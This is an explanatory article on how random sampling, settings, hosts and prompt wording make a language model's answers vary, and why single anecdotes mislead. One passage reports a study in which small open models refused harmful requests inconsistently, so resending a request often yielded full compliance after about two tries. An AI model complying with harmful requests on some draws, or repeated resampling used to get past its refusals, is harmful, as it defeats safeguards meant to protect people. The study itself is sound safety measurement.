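# Random sampling, prompt wording and what one anecdote shows about a language model

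## What a language model's typical behaviour is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a request (the prompt), it produces an answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Much of what people believe about these products comes from single exchanges, such as a screenshot in which a chatbot recommends walking to a car wash, or a post that compares a clever answer from one model with a foolish answer from another. Each exchange shows one run, meaning one complete answer to one prompt in a fresh conversation. A second run of the same prompt may turn out differently because the model generates every answer partly at random, and changing the wording of the prompt can also change the answers. How much a single run shows about a model therefore depends on what other answers the model could have given, and how often it would give them.

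### How a model writes an answer

Language models produce text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for the company's Claude models. At each step the model takes in the prompt plus its own unfinished answer and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The process then repeats, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

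A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow the weather will be" and the only possible next words are "sunny" with a score of 2, "cloudy" with 1.5 and "wet" with 0.

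| Temperature | sunny | cloudy | wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The words rank in the same order in every row, because dividing all the scores by one number doesn't change their order. Chance also affects which word is chosen in every row. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-ranked word gets nearly all the probability, but even at exactly zero, identical requests sometimes get different answers. On some of the newest models, users can no longer lower the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, lists 1.0 as the only value allowed for that earlier model.

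Most of the random draws make little difference to what a model writes. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of about a million tokens of model reasoning, found that most were close to certain, including word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. It found substantial uncertainty only in a minority of tokens, often connecting words such as "however", "since" or "thus", after which the reasoning can go several ways.

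Every token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one draw at such a fork can determine everything after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, illustrate this with a question about the British head of state. An answer that starts by giving the year as 2021 goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, while one that starts with 2024 names King Charles. To look for forks in real answers from GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI model, they took one finished answer, swapped in the other probable tokens at each position, and had the model complete the text many times from there. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, where the completions switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

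Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so there are many more points at which their text could go one way or another. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested two small open models on competition mathematics. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that state the answer, and fed the rest back to the model as the first step of its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then reached the right answer 94.8% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 71.4%. When the researchers changed the result inside that first step by 1 or by 10, accuracy fell to 28.5% and 37.0% respectively.

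A researcher may insert an error that the model would not have produced by itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of artificial edits to a model's reasoning do not reliably predict the effects of text resampled from the model. But Liao and colleagues also examined unedited runs, and found that accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step pointed to a wrong answer. The gap appeared on both easy and hard questions.

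Random draws late in a model's working can also change its answer. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut off a model's working three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. On olympiad science questions that the open model GPT-OSS-120B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, it reached the same answer again 66% of the time when the original answer was correct and 22% of the time when it was wrong.

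### The output distribution and the success rate

A language model's output distribution for a given prompt and settings is the set of all answers the model could give, each with its probability. An answer's probability is how often it would turn up over endless repeats of the prompt. There are too many possible texts to write out the whole distribution, but resampling (repeating the same prompt with the same settings) gives a rough picture of it.

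When a question has a right answer or a task has a clear test, the success rate is often enough to describe a model's typical behaviour. The success rate, written p, is the total probability of all the answers that pass, or equivalently the share of runs that would pass if the runs continued forever.

If a model passes a prompt with probability p = 0.7, one run fails 30% of the time. Three runs all pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%, and all fail about 3% of the time. The other 63% of the time, three runs include both a pass and a failure. If a thousand people try the prompt once each, around three hundred of them can honestly post a failure, even though the model usually passes.

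The success rate applies to a single prompt and is easy to confuse with a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Iwase and colleagues separately define a probability for each problem and the average over problems. A benchmark score of 70% can arise because every question has p = 0.7, or because the model always solves seven questions in ten and never solves the other three. Repeating a failed question may well produce a pass in the first case but never in the second. Liao and colleagues ran 60 competition problems 64 times each and found that the models they tested fell between these extremes. The DeepSeek model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 38 of the 60, so neither "it can solve this" nor "it can't solve this" describes it well on those problems.

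### Variance in plain words

The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical result lies from the average. For the number of passes in n independent runs, each with probability p of passing, it equals the square root of n × p × (1 − p). With 100 runs at p = 0.7, the average count is 70 and the standard deviation is about 4.6, so a count of 66 or 74 is not unusual. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The standard deviation of each count is about 5, so chance could easily explain the two-question difference.

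Variance is the standard deviation squared. It is harder to picture than the standard deviation, but when several independent sources of variation act together, their variances add up to the total variance. This makes it possible to say what share of the variance wording accounts for.

Suppose a question has two equally common wordings, and the model's success rate is 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. The average is 0.7, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each success rate differs from the average by 0.2, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04, or 19% of the variance. Random sampling contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17, or 81%. Yet people who use the second wording see five times as many failures as people who use the first. Wording can have a large practical effect even when it accounts for a small share of the variance, because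 random sampling adds so much variance to single pass-or-fail results.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured such shares by asking 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each model. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36% and repeat runs for 11%; the rest came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51%, 4% and 34%. The shares therefore depended heavily on what the researchers measured. The 36% also reflects more than rewording, since several prompts included an extra instruction, such as to answer in the role of a highly creative person. Prompts that only reworded the same request might well have produced a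 smaller figure.

### The range a claim covers

"The model usually gets this right" is incomplete until the speaker settles what "this" refers to. It may mean one exact prompt, all reasonable wordings of the request, or a whole kind of task. In the example with two wordings, the model is right 90% of the time on the first and 50% on the second, so the claim is true of the first wording and of the average over both (70%), but not of the second. The claim may also be true of every wording of one request but false of the whole kind of task, as when a model solves one famous riddle however it is worded but fails most other riddles of that type.

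The middle range needs a boundary, because almost any change to a prompt could count as a rewording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a strict one, under which two prompts are variants of one question only if they share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that rule, adding "think step by step" or asking for a one-word answer creates a different test.

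As for the widest range, Wang points out that sometimes only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions, or a famous open problem. Usually people care about the ability behind the questions. The choice of questions is then another source of luck, and repeating the same ones does not reduce it. Someone who gives a model a single riddle a hundred times will know its success rate on that riddle quite well, but will know very little about how well it solves riddles in general.

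### What else belongs to the tested system

The definition of the output distribution assumed fixed settings, which in a commercial chatbot include much more than temperature. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the company places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises this text in its Claude apps from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. A model can therefore behave differently in the app than through the API, under the same name.

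Stored memories can also affect a model's answer, so a new chat may not be a fresh start. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that may shape an answer. ChatGPT can show some of these sources below a response, but it leaves them out when the user shares the conversation through a link, so a stranger who opens the link can't check them. Users who want a fresh start can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized".

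Models also differ in their default reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's migration guide gives the default as high on Claude Fable 5.2 and medium on Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who switches from Opus to Fable without specifying the effort changes both the model and the effort, and gets no error message about the change in effort.

Finally, two people who compare screenshots from "ChatGPT" may be comparing different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the model that answers depends on the user's plan, the selected thinking level and the progress of a rollout, and another model may take over once the user reaches a limit. In Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, an automatic mode picks a model for each request based on the request's complexity and which models are available. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat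 available for all users* (2026) adds that the set of models will change over time. Copilot users can at least see the model's name by hovering over the response.

### Three claims people base on anecdotes

"This model cannot do X" means that the model's success rate is zero, or close to it, over some range of prompts. If the claim is that the rate is exactly zero for one exact prompt, a single genuine pass refutes it. A single failure is much weaker evidence for the claim, since a model with a success rate of 0.7 fails three times in ten on average. Often the speaker means something milder, that the model is too unreliable for the job. If the job requires 99 passes in 100, one failure in a handful of runs is already a reason for concern, but it is evidence of unreliability and doesn't settle whether the model can do the task.

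The claim "A is better than B" compares their success rates over the same range, under comparable settings. Luck can reverse the result. If A passes 70% of the time and B 60%, and each gets one run, B passes while A fails in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of such comparisons. A screenshot of any of these could wrongly convince readers that B is better.

Testing the claim that a model has become worse requires runs from before the supposed change, which few people keep, and a system that is otherwise unchanged. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. It had, but Anthropic investigated and traced the reports to three changes in its products, not to a change in the model. According to LeadDev, a site for software engineers, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that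 made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning during a session, and added a system prompt on April 16 that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Anthropic found the API unaffected, so a developer who called the model directly would not have encountered these faults. The developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models did not cause them.

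## How much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated

Researchers can directly test how much an answer depends on chance by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the results. They have done this with requests ranging from lists of brands to repairs of real software. How much the answers differ depends heavily on the task, particularly on whether the model's success rate is close to 0, close to 1 or in between.

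### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the top-ranked token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't, because rounding errors can differ between runs and change which token ranks first.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer rounds each result. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model needs a huge number of sums for every token, and a different order can slightly change the scores of the candidate tokens.

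*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changing order to the way servers handle many users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, though it does not mix one user's text into another's answer. When there are few requests, for instance, it may split one long sum among processor cores that would otherwise sit idle. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. The article rejects the common explanation that the order changes because graphics chips (GPUs), which run most models, do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Its test program repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result each time.

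Such small changes matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each run, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so different texts can be equally accurate. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change slows the model. In a separate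 test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of four small open models, run with greedy decoding, changes across 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the mathematics benchmark MATH500 diverged between setups. With a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits but doubles memory use and running time, only 2.2% did.

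Accuracy varied less than the wording did. In the 16-bit format, the standard deviation of the model's MATH500 score across the 12 setups was about 1 percentage point. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it was 9 points. That test has only 30 problems, though, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The two models in the study that do not write out long reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME 2024.

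A greedy answer can therefore look more definitive than it is. Repeated sampling at a normal temperature gives a steadier estimate because rounding effects average out along with the random draws. When Yuan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 64 runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's score across six setups was only about 0.4 points.

### The same model at different hosts

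Averaging does not remove differences between hosts, the companies that run a model for customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), any company can offer it under the same name. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts, running the 2025 AIME 32 times at each. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon had 83.3% and Microsoft Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of open models, had 36.7%.

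The test required high reasoning effort, but Azure was running old software that ignored this setting and used medium. Microsoft fixed the problem, and Azure matched the leaders at 93.3% in updated results from August 20, 2025. Before the fix, a customer could have repeated a prompt a hundred times on Azure and precisely estimated the model's success rate at medium effort instead of high.

Some hosts also store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, a practice called quantization. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b and found scores on the 2025 AIME between 41.5% and 51.0%. The six services with 8-bit versions scored on average 9 points below the 13 with 16-bit versions. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because the paper also gives the largest gap as 12.5 points, and all the scores are far below those that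 Artificial Analysis obtained from most hosts. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may use lower-precision versions without clearly telling customers.

A host can give different answers without being worse. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of five public services for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Three services differed more from a reference copy than the other two. The cause could be heavy quantization or a harmless difference in the template that the host wraps around the user's message.

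### Safe bets and borderline cases

If a system has probability p of passing on a given prompt, two independent runs of that prompt give different results with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), since either the first passes and the second fails or the reverse.

| Success rate | Two runs disagree | Five runs include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% |
| 70% | 42% | 83% |
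| 50% | 50% | 94% |

Success rates of 1%, 10% and 30% give the same figures as 99%, 90% and 70% respectively, because a model that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always passes.

Language models respond consistently to some harmful requests and inconsistently to others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open models 876 such requests 20 times each, with five runs at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, all 20 verdicts were the same on 68% of the requests. The verdict on a single answer matched the most common of the 20 verdicts 92.5% of the time.

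That average combines topics with very different results. When Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, at least 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed for every self-harm request, but fewer than 16 agreed for 89% of the copyright requests. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

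The 92.5% figure also partly reflects the mix of temperatures. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared single answers with the majority of five, the two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each single answer is one of the five that decide the majority.

Rare answers may matter more than the majority to anyone worried about misuse. In 454 of the roughly 3,500 combinations of request and model, at least one answer fully complied. Larsen estimates that for the median combination in this group, a user would need two tries on average to get such an answer. A screenshot of a refusal can therefore be genuine even if the next person to send the same request gets help.

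The scoring also adds some variation. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but for 9 of these the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not give all five the same verdict. For Llama, this happened on only 1 of 643 such requests. The measured variation also depends on the number of categories. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one verdict, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. The largest of the four models had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Larsen leaves open whether larger models vary less.

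### Open-ended answers

A request for ideas or recommendations has no single right answer, so the measured variation depends on what counts as the same answer. SparkToro, a marketing research firm, had volunteers run 12 prompts asking for brands or products through AI tools, 2,961 times in total. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT or Google's AI search had less than a 1 in 100 chance of naming the same brands twice, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming them in the same order.

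Lists from repeated answers rarely match exactly, even when each item appears fairly consistently. For example, if ten brands each have an independent 70% chance of appearing in an answer, the probability that two answers agree about a given brand, by both including it or both leaving it out, is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability that they agree about all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%.

SparkToro similarly found that the share of answers mentioning a brand was more consistent than the brand's position in the list. Search Engine Land reports the study's conclusion that positions are so unstable that they are effectively meaningless. A company therefore learns more from appearing in 70 of 100 ChatGPT answers than from being first in one. Some of the variation may come from stored memories and other settings in the volunteers' accounts. The study's co-author Rand Fishkin lists whether API results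 match those of real users as an open question.

The plastic-bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues used the models' default settings and involved no personal history. Repeat runs accounted for 11% of the variance in originality, which probably understates how much a single idea varies. The researchers scored each answer by the average originality of its ideas, and answers contained about 48 ideas on average, so much of the random variation in individual ideas cancelled out. The 11% also depends on which models are compared. The 12 models ranged from the small Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro, which increased the share of the variance explained by model choice. Repeat runs would account for a larger share in a comparison of two models of similar quality.

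A model's average score also doesn't show how often it does exceptionally well. Grok 4.1 ranked third for average originality but produced 66 of the top 1% of answers, more than five times its proportional share. Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first on average, produced 35. One brilliant answer from Grok may therefore reflect a real strength that most of its answers do not show. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs to estimate how often such answers occur.

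### Long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a web browser. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an early difference between two runs can make their later steps differ too.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 problems from real software projects. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations ran the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer changes an agent and its score rises from 31% to 33% in one run, luck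 alone could explain the rise.

Total scores vary less than results on single problems, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over 500 problems. The model DeepSWE-preview, run with the scaffold R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. The other 37% or so that it would solve at least once would have both successes and failures.

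If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and fewer than 1% all five times. The actual figures are much closer together, so there must be many problems that the agent almost always solves or almost always fails. The stronger Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of problems on an average run with the other scaffold, had mixed results on a smaller share, 27%.

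Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

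At temperature zero, repeated runs separated later, but their total scores were no steadier. The setting could also make an agent worse. With the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at either temperature. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore measure a less capable system than the one people use.

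Scores on individual office tasks can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 jobs in ordinary business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. The score for each job was the weighted share of checkpoints the agent passed, such as whether a bill existed with the right date. The researchers reset the software before every run, and some agents attempted the same job three times. These are the scores for one job, processing an expense claim.

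| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

On another job, handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0. Shi and colleagues ran four models repeatedly on the benchmark, and taking the best of three runs instead of a single run raised their average score by about 8 points.

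Shi and colleagues write that variation is greatest on complex jobs that involve several applications, because these have more decisions at which a run can go wrong. They illustrate the claim with two jobs but do not measure how variation grows with length. Their explanation is plausible, though, and is consistent with the larger swings of the reasoning models in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

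Small error rates compound over long tasks, which is another reason to expect results to vary. If an agent passes each of 12 checkpoints with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it passes all of them only 54% of the time. An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can therefore be about as unpredictable as a coin toss over the whole task. With 60 such checkpoints, the success rate drops to 5%, and the result becomes predictable again because the agent nearly always fails. Most of *SaaS-Bench* was like this second case, since no model completed more than 3.8% of the jobs in full. Most runs would have failed under pass-or-fail scoring, but their partial scores differed widely.

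The expense claim also demonstrates that a single run shows little about a model's consistency. All three models scored 0.10 at least once. Doubao did so every time, but Qwen could score 0.80 on a better run. Gemini and Doubao had identical scores until the third run, so even two runs would not have separated them.

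## How much answers vary when the prompt is reworded

A tester can measure a model's success rate on one exact prompt by repeating it. Other people will ask for the same thing in other words, and the model may do better or worse with their wording. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's success rate changes when the same request is paraphrased or formatted differently. A paraphrase asks for the same thing in different words and has the same correct answer.

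### A separate success rate for every wording

Suppose again that a model passes 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another. A thousand runs of the first wording will estimate its success rate to within about two percentage points, but they don't measure the success rate of the second. A tester has to run each wording many times to tell the effect of wording from the effect of chance.

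Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested rewording with the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark of PhD-level science. They gave each question to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 times after the words "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". The polite version's success rate was 61 percentage points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another.

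Chance can't explain a gap as large as 61 points. With 100 runs of each version, if the true success rates are equal, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so a 61-point gap is nearly nine standard deviations. The largest of 198 such differences might reach about 20 points by luck, so the smaller entries in the report's list of extreme questions, at 22 or 23 points, are less convincing.

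A polite phrase can have such an effect because the model computes every token's score from the whole prompt, including the parts a person would ignore. The researchers used temperature zero, which probably made the effect larger because the model then always picks the top-ranked token. If the right answer has a probability of 51% with one wording and 49% with another, a model at temperature zero will nearly always be right with the first and nearly always wrong with the second. At temperature 1, it would be right 51% and 49% of the time. Someone using a chatbot at its normal settings may therefore see smaller swings than the researchers did.

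### When a reworded question is still the same question

Only some changes to a prompt count as paraphrases. Replacing "please" with "I order you to" counts, because the task, the content and the correct answer stay the same. A purely visual change of format, such as writing the answer options as [A] and [B] instead of (A) and (B), also counts. Adding a request for a one-word answer does not count under the strict rule described earlier.

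An added fact can change the question. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, but at about 70°C on top of Mount Everest. A model that changes its answer when the user mentions Everest is responding correctly, and the difference is not prompt sensitivity.

Typos usually don't change a question's meaning, but some do. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, counts an altered prompt as equivalent if the expected answer is unchanged and no necessary information is missing. In the study, GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted words, or words split or run together, and found five that failed this test. Some failures came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than", others from deleting a small word such as "of" or "to". For example, deleting "to" from "the price rose to 50 dollars" makes 50 dollars the size of the increase instead of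 the new price.

Some faulty rewordings are harder to notice. Sadrieh (2026) checked existing prompt templates by hand while preparing the data for *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. One template had turned a test of how a passage continues into a test of what its topic is. Another asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and counted only "other location" as correct. No model could be expected to guess that label without seeing the list of categories. If a tester left such prompts in, the failures would look like prompt sensitivity even though the prompts were at fault.

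### Early findings

In 2023 and 2024, several studies reported that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly alter a model's score. The models they tested are long outdated.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the punctuation between a label and its text, and the style of numbering. Each prompt contained one or more solved examples followed by a new case. In one extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on a task differed by 76 points between two formats. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points and the median was 6.4.

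Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test cases. A tester who used only one format could therefore have been confident of the wrong general conclusion, even with plenty of data.

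For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks, and people removed the faulty ones. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" had opposite effects on two versions of Google's Flan-T5, lowering the smaller version's performance by 28% on average and raising the larger version's by 46%.

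The fall from first to ninth place overstates the usual effect. Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two wordings whose rankings differed most, from well over a hundred candidates, and scored each wording on only 100 examples. With so few examples, a model's score can easily be 5 points too high or too low by chance, which is enough to swap the ranks of closely matched models.

### Newer models and more kinds of change

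*Brittlebench* tests whether larger and better-trained models stop being affected by such details, as researchers have often assumed. It covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues made four kinds of change to each question and recorded the largest resulting drop in accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks. These are the drops in percentage points for three of the models.

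| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Symbols or blanks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added role, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, an average drop of up to about 21%, comes from the second row. Adding five quotation marks before and after the prompt reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 43.5% to 21.9%. Few users would type such a prompt. The typos were also heavier than most people's, because the software had a 50% chance of altering each word. With these typos, Claude's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.4%, so it still answered most of the questions it got right in clean text.

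True paraphrases made almost no difference to Claude's average. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each question, one changing mainly the words, one mainly the sentence structure, and one with no set rule. Claude's best and worst average scores were only 0.44 points apart. GPT-5's were 5.66 points apart, because it scored 74.0% on the original wording and between 68.3% and 69.4% on the three paraphrases. GPT-5 seems to have had an advantage with the original text, perhaps because these public questions were in its training data.

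The comparison between the two models is also uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues allowed for the small number of benchmarks, the plausible range was 0.28 to 2.00 points for Claude and 1.24 to 12.35 for GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its scores might vary less at a higher setting. In a separate test, though, reasoning helped Claude only slightly. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and 2.8 when it didn't.

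Wording changes that leave a multiple-choice question readable can lower scores much more on a programming task. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs, word-level changes cut the score of the open model Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied broken words into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run even when the logic was right.

*Brittlebench* also reports that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Spearman's correlation, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 when they are identical and 0.94 when two neighbours in a ranking of six are swapped. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, equivalent to two or three such swaps, and below 0.7 for quotation marks and blank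 lines. Ordinary rewording therefore mostly reordered models that were close together.

### Why the share for wording is an upper bound

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the way the prompt is written. They set Y to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and split its variance into two components:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

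Here D stands for the question and P for the version of the prompt. The first component measures how much each question's average result, taken over all the versions, varies from question to question. It is large when some questions are easy for the model and others hard. The second component measures how much the results vary between versions of one question, averaged over the questions.

Suppose a tester asks a model three questions, each worded in ten ways. The model gets the first right every time, the second five times and the third never. The overall average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The questions' averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the variance between them is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.083. These two components add up to the total of 0.25, and the prompt's share of the total variance is 0.083/0.25,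 or one third.

On the second question, the model may have failed five times because those five versions misled it. It may also have a 50% success rate on every version, in which case ten single runs would typically give about five passes and five failures. The researchers ran each version of each question only once, so they can't separate these explanations, and their formula assigns all the variation to the prompt. With several runs per version, they could have calculated a third component, the average variance between runs of identical text, and removed it. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper bound.

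The estimate was roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones. Chance probably had a limited effect on Claude's results, since the researchers ran it at temperature zero. But the estimate covers heavy typos and rows of quotation marks as well as paraphrases, so it doesn't mean that half the variation in everyday results comes from people's choice of words.

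### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

An automatic scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong because of its unexpected format. If rewording the prompt leads the model to write "It's Paris" instead of "B", the model's score can fall even though its answer has not changed.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, using a scoring program that read only the first character of each response. The models averaged 79.6% when they answered directly. When the prompt asked them to reason first, the average dropped to 14.2%, worse than guessing, because the responses now began with words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers searched the same responses for the final answer instead, the average rose to 75.5%, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the scoring.

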